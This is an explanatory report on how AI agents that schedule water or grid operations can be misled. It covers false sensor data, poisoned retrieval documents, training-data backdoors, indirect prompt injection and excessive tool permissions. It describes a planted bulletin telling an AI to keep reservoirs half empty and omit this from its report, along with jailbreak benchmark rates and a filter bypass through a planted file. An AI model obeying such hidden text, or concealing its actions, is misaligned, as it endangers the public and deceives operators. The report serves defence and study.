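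An attacker may not need the grid's plans to fake its readings. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) used historical measurements and general knowledge of how power flows to reconstruct the relationships between readings. The residual measures how far readings are from anything physically possible, so residual-based detection misses a false state that is physically possible, however the attacker arrived at it. Xiao and Weng add that grid companies increasingly send their measurements to outside analytics platforms, where the data could leak. An agent that sends readings to a model on another company's servers creates another copy that could leak.

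Another kind of test tracks the estimates over time. Hoque and colleagues found that such a test caught a sudden false step almost at once but only 10% of the slowest false drifts, because it gradually adjusted to them. A second test, which learned the patterns that normal changes in demand produce across the whole grid, caught every drift on a 14-bus grid and 48% of the slowest drifts on a 118-bus grid. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a check based on the grid's layout, because a detector that learns from the same measurements as the attacker cannot easily distinguish an attack from ordinary variation.

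It is less clear how much physical damage these attacks could do. Most studies of the consequences make unrealistically simple assumptions about how operators run a grid, according to *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021). Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single line or generator. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) argues that this makes it hard for attacks to have physical consequences. That argument doesn't carry over to systems without comparable backup, such as a reservoir at the end of a single water main.

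Liu and colleagues also mention that control-room staff usually take part in decisions, and that experienced staff may notice when something is wrong. Version A of the water agent keeps this safeguard as long as the operator looks at more than the agent's own summary, but version B loses it because it sets the pumps before anyone has looked.

### Late and outdated feeds

Suppose the link to the reservoir fails at noon, when the level is 5 metres, and the database keeps returning the last value it received. At 8 p.m. the agent plans the night's pumping from a reading of 5 metres, while the true level is 3. It schedules too little pumping, and the town starts the next day short of water. If both sensors use the same link, both readings stay at 5 metres, so the residual test detects no fault.

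A person looking at a chart would probably notice that the water level has been perfectly flat for eight hours, because a real level always varies a little. The agent may not see a chart, because its orchestration code often puts only the latest value into the prompt. If the code also omits the measurement time, nothing in the prompt shows that the value is old. The agent's memory can go stale as well. A note from Monday that pump 2 is out for repair may still affect Friday's schedule, two days after the pump came back.

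Even a working feed can deliver data late. CISA and its partners warn that running AI in the cloud can delay data and that AI systems may not meet the strict timing that some equipment needs. A five-minute delay hardly matters for a reservoir whose level falls 2 centimetres in that time, but a pressure surge in a pipe can be over within seconds. Stale data can also spread. In the grid scenario of Thapa and colleagues, other tools and automated workflows reuse the assistant's incorrect or stale information, which delays containment.

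Attackers can make a feed stale on purpose by blocking new reports or re-sending old ones. These attacks are easier to detect than altered values because they disturb the pattern of messages on the network. Hoque and colleagues' monitor, tested on recorded traffic from grid equipment, detected 98% of the blocking attacks and 87% of the replays, but only 11% to 35% of the attacks that altered values. It also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift, which is a lot for a waterworks with one operator on duty.

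### Wrong forecasts, prices and bulletins

A forecast can be wrong even if it arrives on time and nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the reservoir really is at 5 metres at eight in the morning and the weather service predicts a mild day. The agent expects the town to draw its usual 250 cubic metres an hour, which would leave 1.5 metres at ten in the evening. Instead, the day turns hot and the town draws 350 cubic metres an hour, which would leave only 10 centimetres.

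The agent can detect this error early because the sensors are accurate. By noon the level is 3.6 metres instead of the expected 4.0, and there are ten hours left to start a pump. The agent only has to compare the readings with its expectations during the day, instead of planning only once in the morning. A second forecast would help less than it seems to, since two weather services may rely on the same model.

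A wrong electricity price mostly costs the utility money. If a misplaced decimal point makes noon look like the cheapest hour, the agent pumps at noon and the bill goes up. The effects can be worse for a power grid. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* describes an attack in which false prices lead to overproduction and poor power quality.

Bulletins are harder to check because no sensor can confirm what they say. Suppose the pumps' manufacturer publishes a bulletin that allows ten starts an hour, when the correct limit for this model is four. The agent then decides it can switch the pumps on and off more often to follow the price. Frequent starts overheat a large motor, so the first sign of the mistake may be a rising motor temperature, or a failed pump months later. An engineer who knows the pumps might catch the error in a minute if they saw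 the bulletin.

### Poisoned reference documents

If somebody plants false passages in the document collection that an agent searches, the agent can find them before the real ones and treat them as the utility's rules. It might conclude, for example, that the reservoir is allowed to fall to 20 centimetres when the real minimum is 1 metre.

An attacker can mislead an agent by planting a few documents in the collection it searches. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, covers an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. The attacker still needs a way to add documents, which is hard if only two engineers can do so and easy if the system automatically imports whatever appears on a supplier's website. If the agent names the document behind each claim, a reader can check the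 claim against the approved original, but this only helps if someone opens the original and compares them.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison the text a model is trained on, much of which comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then does something the attacker chose.

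In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training text to poison it, as researchers had assumed. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

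The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The team also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes how a model responds.

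Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the 250-document result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that would break an agent rather than steer it, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also concludes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

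A follow-up in October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor in small agents survived later training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the original training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary piece of text that could turn up naturally on the victim's machine, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The smallest did so on 13.1%. Tests of ability on normal inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

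That attack used far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% corresponds to roughly half a million. Even at that share, the success rate was 10.5% with a rare trigger phrase, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. In a single run with 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. Making an agent act on command therefore seems to take many more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish, although success rose with model size and nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

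Later training can sometimes remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning made models comply with harmful requests, and further training on clean human preference data disabled it. This training taught the models to avoid harmful answers, so it directly targeted the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues used similar preference training, but it barely affected their backdoor, perhaps because ordinary safety examples have little to do with the command they had planted.

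Poisoned training data without a trigger makes a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a random share of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. Their measurements did not fit standard theory, which suggests that the damage grows with the square of the corrupted share, so that cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. In one version of their mathematical model, the same cut reduces the damage by less than a factor of ten, so small amounts of bad text matter more than standard theory suggests.

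The water utility can't inspect the training text of a model it buys or downloads. It can ask the supplier where the text came from, but a more practical defence is to check the agent's actions before they take effect, including by setting hard limits on them. These checks work the same way whether a harmful action comes from a backdoor or an ordinary mistake.

### Drift after a process change

An agent can go wrong even when all its data is true. CISA and its partners use the term "model drift" for a model becoming less accurate because it meets conditions that its training data did not represent, for example after a change to the production process. Suppose a new housing estate raises the town's demand by 10%, to 275 cubic metres an hour. The agent's demand estimate comes from last year's records, so it still predicts a reservoir level of 1.5 metres at ten in the evening, but the measured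 level is 1.15 metres.

A gap on one evening could be chance, but a gap in the same direction every evening for two weeks means something has changed. The utility can catch drift by recording each prediction next to the outcome, and it should expect drift whenever it replaces a pump or connects a new district.

Updating the model with recent data can make things worse if a level sensor is slowly drifting. The readings then move away from the predictions, as they also do when the town changes, and an automatic update would train the model to accept the false readings. Hoque and colleagues' time-based test failed in much the same way when it adjusted to slow drifts. Before anyone retrains the model, somebody needs to find out whether the town or the sensor has changed.

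### Checks on the data

Four checks are within reach of most utilities, and each has gaps.

| Check | False sensor | Stale feed | Wrong forecast or bulletin | Poisoned documents or training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor | Catches it, unless both sensors fail together | Catches it, if it uses another link | Shows the effect on the process | Shows the effect on the process |
| Physical plausibility | Catches jumps, misses slow drift | Catches a level that stays flat while pumps run | Catches absurd values | Catches absurd proposals |
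| Timestamps | No help | Catches it, if the time comes from the sensor | Catches yesterday's forecast | Catches an outdated manual |
| Source authentication | Catches changes made on the way | Catches replays, if the signature covers the time | Confirms the sender, not the content | Protects the utility's own documents only |

An independent sensor is the most useful of these. Two identical sensors on one cable are not independent, so they are close to useless against the a = Hc problem. A float switch that closes when the water drops below 1 metre, with its own wire to the control room, costs little and shares almost nothing with an electronic level sensor. CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or with their own senses.

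Plausibility checks use what engineers know about the plant. If raising a reservoir's level by 2 metres takes 2,000 cubic metres of water and the pumps deliver at most 500 an hour, a sensor that shows that rise in one minute is faulty. Slow drift is harder to detect. If the inflow and outflow meters can each be wrong by 5% at 250 cubic metres an hour, their combined error can reach 25 cubic metres an hour. That equals 2.5 centimetres of water level an hour, so a level sensor could drift by 2 metres over 80 hours and still agree with the meters to within their margin of error.

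Software often timestamps a value when forwarding it, which makes a reading that has stopped updating look current. The timestamp has to come from the device that took the measurement, and the agent's system should reject any reading older than a set limit. It makes sense to do this check in ordinary code before the value enters the prompt, because a language model may well detect an old or impossible number but won't do so every time.

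With source authentication, senders sign their data much as developers sign software releases. This works well for forecasts, prices and bulletins, which come from a few known senders over modern connections, but a lot of older industrial equipment sends its readings unsigned. As with software, a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is right, because a device with a faulty sensor will still sign its wrong readings.

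When a check fails, operators can stop the agent and let the older automation take over. This works for a bad forecast, a poisoned manual or a drifting model, since the PLCs use none of them. But the PLCs start the pumps only when the level reading drops far enough, so they can't be relied on if that reading is false, and someone has to check the water level in person.

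## How instructions hidden in outside text take over an agent

Suppose the pumps' manufacturer publishes a bulletin in which every technical statement is correct. Somebody who broke into the website has added a few sentences below the last paragraph, in white text on a white background. They instruct any AI program that reads the page to keep the reservoirs half empty and to leave this out of its report. A false number in the bulletin could only mislead the water utility's agent about the pumps, but the attacker is using these sentences to try to give the agent a new task.

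This is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker can wait for the agent to read the page and never has to contact the utility, whereas in a direct injection the attacker types to the model.

### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

The orchestration code joins the parts of the prompt into one text. Software then splits that text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. The model uses the whole sequence of numbers to predict the next token. A sentence from the bulletin enters this calculation in the same way as a sentence from the utility's engineers.

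Developers put markers in the model's input to show where the operator's instructions end and a tool's reply begins, but these markers are tokens too. During training, the model learned to give more weight to text after some markers than after others. The software doesn't enforce this weighting, so sufficiently unusual text can override it.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites pasted visitors' text into database commands, so a visitor who typed part of a command could get the database to run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This fix isn't available for a language model, which receives instructions and outside text through the same input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this comparison in December 2025 and warned that prompt injection may never get an equally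 complete fix.

Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either, because the utility wants it to follow some of them. These might include a manual's instruction to keep at least 1 metre of water in the reservoir, or a genuine bulletin's instruction to stop a faulty pump at once. The agent has to judge from the text itself which instructions are legitimate, and attackers write theirs to look legitimate.

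If the attacker succeeds, the orchestration code carries out the model's tool call as usual. A setpoint based on the bulletin looks exactly like one based on the reservoir levels. If the agent also saves the instruction in its memory, the instruction can return in the next day's prompt, even after the manufacturer has cleaned its website. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, therefore recommend treating the model as an untrusted source of code, whose output other software must check before running it.

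### Where the text can arrive

An attacker needs a place to write that the agent will later read. An infrastructure operator has many.

| Route | Who could write there | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor bulletins and web pages | The vendor, or anyone who breaks into its site | To check for new limits or faults |
| Emails | Anyone who knows the address | To sort the inbox or summarise a thread |
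| Maintenance tickets | Staff, contractors, sometimes customers reporting a leak | To find earlier faults on the same pump |
| Log fields | Anyone who can cause an entry | To investigate an alarm |
| Retrieved manuals | Anyone who can add files to the collection | To look up a procedure |
| Tool replies and descriptions | Whoever runs the tool | The orchestration code adds them to the prompt |
| Messages from other agents | An agent that has itself read hostile text | To share a task |

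Log fields are an easily overlooked source of outside text. Many systems record the user name from a failed login, so an outsider can put text in the log by entering it as a user name. Tool descriptions can also carry hidden instructions, and the agent reads them before it uses the tool. ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber agency, and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, whether or not the descriptions are true.

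In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers steal data through instructions hidden in an email, without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The hidden text may also come from another AI. Forkast reports that an agent used prompt injection against other automated systems in safety tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

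Water levels and hourly prices are much safer inputs than text if the agent's software accepts only numbers within a set range, such as 0 to 6, because a written instruction cannot get through. The water agent could receive most of what it needs this way, though not the bulletins.

### What the tests found

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, in scenarios such as sorting emails and fixing code. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

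In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The second condition matters for version A of the water agent because an operator who reads only the agent's summary might approve a schedule that an attacker wrote.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the water agent does, at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. The attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. But they had only one message per attempt and could not build on the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, but later tests showed that a better-trained attacker can exceed them.

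Some of the successful attacks also worked in other scenarios and against other models. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked against the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a utility uses could therefore develop attacks against the most resistant one.

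Those models are now old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and collects the best attacks into a benchmark. In September Anthropic published benchmark results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model. The benchmark used 1,804 stored attacks in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 on a single attempt in 0.1% of cases and within 15 attempts in 1.0%. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, in 9.2% of cases and against most others in 24% to 53%.

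Scores on stored attacks go out of date. The Decoder reported that when Claude Opus 5 came out, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. The September system card lists 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from newer competitions. The attacks have improved, so the higher rate may not mean that the model is weaker.

*FrontierBreach*, a November benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. With five tries per case, the attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the order of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 isn't certain. Anthropic's models rank first on the benchmark Anthropic published, but behind Google's and OpenAI's on this one.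 A utility shouldn't put much trust in any single ranking, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained by the choice of test.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A person can adapt an attack to get around a defence, unlike a stored attack. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

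Anthropic's system card has a similar comparison for current models. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All three models used step-by-step reasoning.

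| Model | Older attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, no filter | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 rose from under 3% in the first test to over 90% in the second, although the model had not changed. In February, an attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. A success rate near zero may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to the model's resistance.

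Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive toward the attacker, because real attackers don't know the exact target and each attempt risks detection. That objection is fair for a secret system, but the water utility's agent runs on an open-source framework and perhaps on a model that anyone can rent. An attacker could build a rough copy, practise on it undetected for weeks, and send the real agent only the text that worked.

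When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly related to hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger Shade came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. A utility that tests Fable 5.1 may therefore sometimes be running Opus 4.8 instead.

### Why a low rate can still be too high

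If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 100, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If an attacker gets the water agent to read one hostile text every day for a year, that chance is 97% at 1% per attempt. At 0.1%, Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark, it is still 31%. Only hostile texts count towards n, so reading thousands of harmless emails does not raise the risk.

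Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1 in 100 utilities has set up its agent so badly that every attack works, while the other 99 are immune. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen utility still have only a 1% chance of any success, because repetition doesn't help against an immune agent. The Shade results partly fit this pattern. With a success rate of 2.68%, the formula predicts that 200 attempts would break Opus 5 in 99.6% of scenarios, but the older attacker broke it in 27 of 40, or 68%. In a test where Opus 5 operated a computer screen, all five successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a similar task succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, where the formula predicts almost 100%.

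The formula can also underestimate the risk when p is measured on early attempts, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises p over time.

A third complication is that many operators may use the same agent. If 100 utilities use agents with the same model and settings, and those agents read the same poisoned bulletin, they will tend to all follow the hidden instructions or all ignore them. At a 1% success rate, the average number of compromised utilities is still one, but there could be a 99% chance that none are compromised and a 1% chance that all 100 are. In a region where utilities rely on their neighbours for help in an emergency, 100 simultaneous failures would be much worse than one isolated failure a year.

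### Trained resistance and filters

Developers train their models to ignore injected instructions by showing them many examples and rewarding the right response. This training seems to matter more than the model's general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between models' resistance to injected instructions and their scores on a hard science test, and that link could have been due to chance.

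Training can also improve a model's resistance to hidden instructions in one kind of text but not another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it got worse at resisting instructions in text that staff paste in themselves. When an engineer pastes a vendor's email into the chat, the model receives it as part of the engineer's own message, without the best clue that it came from outside.

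In October, OpenAI reported a similar gap for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross. Teaching a model to distrust commands in documents strengthens its resistance, but the model may then also ignore a real bulletin with instructions to stop a pump.

Filters are separate programs that look for attacks. Some inspect incoming text before the model acts on it, and others inspect the model's proposed action and block it if it looks dangerous. In the stronger Shade test, a filter of the first kind cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but against Sonnet 5 only from 19% to 16%. In Anthropic's 110 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without filters and none succeeded with both kinds switched on.

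Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both filters independently, but a case from August shows that one attack can get past both. An outside firm had tested the same combination in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and measured an attack success rate of 0.00%. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

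Rehberger got an agent to load a planted file without telling it to do anything harmful. The agent tried to summarise a web page, ran into an error, and downloaded an archive by another route. It sensibly refused to run the program inside and wrote a small script instead. But it ran that script in the attacker's folder, where the script loaded the planted file in place of a standard component. The filter on incoming content had no suspicious command to detect, and each of the agent's actions looked ordinary. A control-room agent that can write and run code has the same weakness, even if its model never follows injected instructions.

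Filters cost money, take time and raise false alarms. If the water agent reads 200 outside texts a day and the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, it holds back two genuine texts a day, or about 730 a year. Staff have to check each one because it might be the bulletin about the faulty pump. After finding nothing wrong 700 times in a row, they may start releasing texts without reading them.

### Designs that separate reading from deciding

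Developers can design the system so that hostile text can influence very little, instead of trying to recognise it. One way is to use two models. The first, the reader, receives the bulletin but has no tools and can only fill in a form with values such as the maximum number of pump starts per hour. Ordinary code checks that this value is a whole number between 1 and 20 before passing it to the second model, the planner, which has the tools but never receives the bulletin's words.

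An injected command can't reach the planner through that field, but it can still make the reader enter 10 instead of the bulletin's 4. The utility would then have to catch the error by other means. *WaterAdmin*, the simulated water system that rates coming demand on a five-step scale, already works in roughly this way. An injected notice could raise or lower a rating, but it could not convey anything outside the scale.

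The form also makes this design less useful. If the manufacturer warns that the bearings fail in hot weather and the form has no field for it, the warning never reaches the planner. The designer has to anticipate everything worth knowing, even though reading unexpected text was one of the main reasons to use a language model.

CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps more flexibility. It works in these steps:

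1. A planner model reads only the operator's request and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from a document, a second model without tools extracts it.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from several others inherits all their labels.
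4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the operator's policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

The water utility's policy might let a setpoint depend on sensor readings and forecast temperatures, but require an operator's approval if the setpoint was derived, even indirectly, from a bulletin. Persuasive wording in the bulletin would not remove this requirement, because the interpreter checks only the label that records the setpoint's sources.

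On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The loss was modest, but these tasks are mostly predictable. When Foerster and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Those agents' work is hard to plan in advance because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. The researchers also found that an attacker could alter what is on the screen to make the agent follow the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

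Someone at the utility has to write the policy and update it when the work changes. Hostile values get through if it is too loose, and operators face constant approval requests if it is too strict, which risks the same fatigue as the filters. Microsoft's FIDES, a related system from 2025 that also labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, depends on good policies too.

A simpler rule doesn't require tracking values. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison warned against giving one agent all three of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Meta turned this into a "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of these three: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside.

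Willison's version addresses data theft, so it is too lenient for pumps, where an attacker could empty a reservoir without getting any information out. Under Meta's version, the tool that writes setpoints counts as both sensitive access and the power to change things, so version B breaks the rule as soon as it reads a bulletin. The utility could comply by removing the bulletins or by having an operator approve each schedule, which turns version B into version A. The rule is most limiting for jobs that need all three, such as reading a supplier's email, checking it against the pump's records and sending a reply.

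### Can design contain what training cannot remove?

The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but noted that OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. As long as models receive instructions and data through the same input, their resistance will be partial. The templates that worked across nine models suggest a weakness in instruction-following itself rather than a mistake by one developer, and the stronger Shade shows how quickly reassuring test results can worsen. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude scheduling a city's water.

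The same Gray Swan attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 6.5% of cases against Fable 5 and in 1.0% against its successor, Fable 5.1. This is a real improvement and supports optimism about training. But an attacker chooses which text to send, so an average over stored attacks is a weak basis for letting an agent control equipment.

Those who expect system design to contain the problem mostly accept that models will remain vulnerable. According to Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance recommends limiting the impact of successful manipulation. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that keep untrusted input away from decisions about what to do next. The two camps therefore disagree more about how much useful work an agent can still do under a strict enough design than about the models themselves.

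Whether an agent's reading can be separated from its deciding depends on the job. Tomorrow's pump schedule needs only a few levels, temperatures and prices, which fit in numeric fields with fixed limits. Separation sacrifices little usefulness here, and it holds against attack texts that nobody has thought of yet. But to find out why a pump keeps failing, the agent has to read manuals, tickets and bulletins and use what it finds to decide where to look next, so the text has to influence the plan. No filter or trained behavior measured so far is reliable enough to let such an agent also change a setpoint unsupervised.

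## How tool access turns a wrong decision into an action

In version A, a bad setpoint from the water agent stays on a screen until an operator types it in or rejects it. In version B, the tool carries it out and the pumps respond within seconds. This happens whether the setpoint came from bad code, false data or a hidden instruction, or from a vague request or an ordinary mistake by the model.

### One tool call from start to finish

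Suppose that at nine in the evening the agent in version B chooses a new target level for one of the reservoirs.

1. The model names a tool, "set reservoir target", and two values: reservoir 1 and 4.5 metres.
2. The orchestration code checks that the tool exists and that the values have the right form. "4.5" passes and "quite full" does not.
3. The SCADA server checks that the agent's login is valid and that the account may write setpoints.
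4. The SCADA software stores the new target and passes it to the PLC, which starts a pump.
5. The tool returns a short text, such as "accepted", which the model reads before it chooses the next step.

No step tests whether 4.5 metres is a sensible level. A valid login and a well-formed number are enough.

The reply "Accepted" in step 5 means only that the software stored the number. The pump may still be off because its breaker has tripped, and the agent finds out only if it reads the water level again later.

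Sometimes a tool call works but its reply never reaches the model. The model then sees an error message and may well call the tool again. Repeating "set the target to 4.5 metres" does no harm, but repeating "raise the target by 0.5 metres" raises the target each time. If the target starts at 5 metres and the first two replies are lost, a third call brings it to 6.5 metres, and a reservoir with 6-metre walls overflows.

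### Permissions wider than the job

The water agent needs permission only to set two target levels. An engineer in a hurry might give it a copy of an operator's login, which can also change alarm limits, stop the chlorine dosing and start any pump in the city. The agent works just as well with the extra permissions, so nobody has a reason to remove them later.

An agent can also pick up permissions that nobody meant to give it. If the server it runs on holds another program's key to the utility's cloud storage, any command the agent runs there can use that key. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) treats this inherited authority as a separate problem from overly powerful tools. Goel, who works at Microsoft, built a small agent on GPT-5.1 with five tools and ran it ten times in each of four situations, first without a control and then with one.

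| Unsafe behaviour | Control | Runs without the control | Runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the command line when simple file tools would do | List of allowed tools | 40% | 0% |
| Following instructions planted in a file | Content filter | 90% | 50% |
| Reading secrets stored on the computer | Removing the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| Running a script that sends secrets out | Policy check on scripts | 100% | 0% |

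The case in the first row involved no attacker. The agent's task required only reading and writing files, but in four runs out of ten it used a more powerful tool because one was available.

Seeing no unsafe behaviour in ten runs doesn't show that a control eliminates it, because there would be a 5% chance of that result even if the true rate were 26%. GPT-5.1 is also an old model by now. But three of the four controls take something away from the agent or block what it tries to run, so their effect should depend less on the model than the content filter's does.

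### A trusted program working for the wrong person

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write to a folder where the system also kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions misuses to do what they could not do themselves.

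An agent can easily become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its permissions, because it takes requests in plain language from many people. May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrates this with an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, its owners give it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and they review those permissions only when they first deploy it. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one that nobody considered risky, and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The fraud takes longer to find because the logs attribute these actions to the agent, just as they do for its normal work.

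In the agencies' patching scenario, the attacker needs no technical skill. An organisation lets an agent install security updates and gives it write access to nearly every file on company devices. A malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply the latest patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting the record of who came through the firewall.

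Two faults made this possible. The agent had permission to delete logs, which it did not need for installing patches, and no software checked whether the person making the request was authorized to make it. Correcting either fault would have saved the logs.

The same thing can happen with good intentions. Suppose a maintenance planner at the water utility, who may file work orders but not change setpoints, asks the agent to keep reservoir 2 low on Thursday for an inspection. The request is reasonable, and the agent lowers the setpoint. The planner doesn't know that a contractor is draining reservoir 1 on the same day. An operator would have known, which is why the utility lets only operators change setpoints.

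### Outdated permissions and chains of calls

Some systems look up an agent's permissions only when it starts, then store them. This saves a little time on every call, but the stored permissions can go out of date. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a customer-support agent with a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored approval and can call account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The organisation has also failed to separate this agent from other agents, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

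At a waterworks, an outdated permission can be dangerous even without an attacker. Suppose that at 10 a.m. the control room withdraws the agent's permission to run pump 2 because a crew is opening the pipe behind it. If the agent last loaded its permissions at midnight, it can still send the start command at 11 a.m. The crew's safety then depends on someone having locked out the pump's power supply.

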